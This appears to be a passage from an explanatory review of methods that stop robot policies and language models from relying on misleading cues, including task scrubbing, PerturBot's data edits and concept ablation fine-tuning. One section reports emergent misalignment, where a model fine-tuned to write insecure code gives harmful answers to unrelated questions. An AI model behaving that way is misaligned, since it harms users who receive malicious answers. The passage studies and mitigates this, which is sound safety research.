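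In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies rely on the scene or the instruction. They trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from the visual features. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the vision network, so the network learns to make the task harder to identify. The designer has to label the tasks but doesn't have to know that the camera angle is the cue.

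The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle.

| Model | Success, angles swapped | Shortcut rate | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
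| π₀ | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π₀.₅ | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Unscrubbed models trained on the same data had shortcut rates from 0% to 100%, so the data alone don't determine whether a policy becomes confused. Scrubbing worked least well on π₀.₅, where one of the three runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90% and success at familiar angles fell by 21 points. On a real robot, SmolVLA-V1 went from 0% to 100% success when the experimenters swapped both the cup's colour and the background, but each condition had only one training run.

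A simple classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so the cue had not been erased. Gerigk and colleagues think that these features kept shifting during training, which made the instruction the more stable signal. Forcing the policy to attend less to the image worked much less well than scrubbing. By their internal measure, it made the instruction the dominant influence, but π₀ still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

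As with some of the coloured-digit results, the team tuned the method on the test conditions. For each model, they chose the scrubbing strength that worked best with swapped cues. They say that how to choose the strength using only familiar conditions is an open problem.

### The opposite error

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, object to weakening any input. A wrist camera can mislead a robot when some other object fills the view, but the robot still needs the camera to guide its grip. They also identify two shortcuts that don't involve vision. A robot that has only picked up bowls may pick one up when told to push it, because it has learned to associate the word "bowl" with picking up. A gripper that closes on nothing may lift anyway, because lifting always follows closing in successful demonstrations.

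Their remedy changes the data. It adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action remains correct. It rewrites instructions in more detail, and it adds segments of random or failed movement, labelled with what the robot actually did. Liu and colleagues tested each part on 50 real pick-and-place cases. They also scored how policies responded to edited inputs, using

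score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

S is the fraction of the required change that the policy makes when an edit alters the correct action. R is how much the policy's action changes when an edit should make no difference. A policy with an S of 0.8 and an R of 0.3 scores 0.75. A policy that ignores the input has an R of zero, but it scores zero because its S is also zero.

| Training | Success | Vision score | Language score | Movement score | Lifts after an empty grasp |
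|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 82% |
| Noise or dropout | 44% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Distracting objects | 52% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 80% |
| Detailed instructions | 54% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 78% |
| Relabelled segments | 56% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 44% |
| All three | 84% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 24% |

With 50 cases, the margins of error are 10 to 14 points, so only the combined result differs clearly from the others on success. The scores may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the edits that test vision add the same kind of distracting object as the training did. Still, each part of the method mainly improved the score for its own input, and noise or dropout improved almost nothing.

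That pattern matters for CofactVLA and task scrubbing because both increase the instruction's influence. If the wording is itself a shortcut, as with the bowl, giving language more weight could make a policy follow the familiar noun even more reliably while neglecting the verb or the scene. Neither team tested for this. A developer who strengthens one input should therefore also test cases where that input is misleading.

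### Removing a concept from a language model

Language models have no separate input for most of the concepts that might mislead them, but a concept often corresponds to a direction among the model's activations. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt and colleagues use interpretability tools to find directions that represent unwanted concepts. They then remove those directions throughout fine-tuning. If h is the list of activations and v a direction of length 1, the model continues with

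h − (h · v)v

Fine-tuning then can't lower its error by relying on that concept, so it has to find another way to fit the data.

The main test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data were consistent with both writing insecure code and being malicious in general, so the model could learn either. Removing the chosen directions cut misaligned answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task, and the developers didn't have to change the data or collect examples of the unwanted behaviour.

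The method depends on somebody recognising the right directions, so Joshi and colleagues' doubts about interpreting activations apply here. Directions can also overlap. If the directions for an answer's length and its accuracy were 60° apart, removing the length direction would also remove a quarter of the accuracy signal, measured by its squared size.

### When the removed information is needed

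All these methods depend on the model not needing the information they remove. The simulated HalfCheetah robot scored −38 with only its latest observation and 820 with the latest two, because it needed the earlier one to judge its speed. But the earlier observation also revealed the previous action, which led the policy to copy that action. Hiding history would therefore have removed a real cause along with the nuisance variable.

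Sometimes the previous action is itself a cause of the next one. If the invented expert halts for one step at every stop sign and then drives on, the camera shows the same sign both times, so a car with no record of its last action can't determine whether it has already stopped. Wen and colleagues' conditioned adversary allows the encoder to use the history in this case. The encoder could work out the right action from the history and pass on only that, which would give the adversary no information it didn't already have. An unconditioned adversary would penalise the same encoder whenever successive actions were correlated.

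Even the conditioned version can remove useful evidence. Braking only after two "hazard" readings in a row gives 92.2% agreement, compared with 90% for following the latest reading. But the earlier reading also helps predict whether the expert was braking at that moment. When the expert isn't braking now, the light is on 32% of the time if the previous reading was "hazard" and 0.6% of the time if it was "clear". The adversary can use this information, so keeping the earlier reading increases the encoder's penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, agreement falls back to 90%.

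Error on the expert's recordings is lowest with no penalty, so developers have to choose the penalty's strength using tests that break the correlation.
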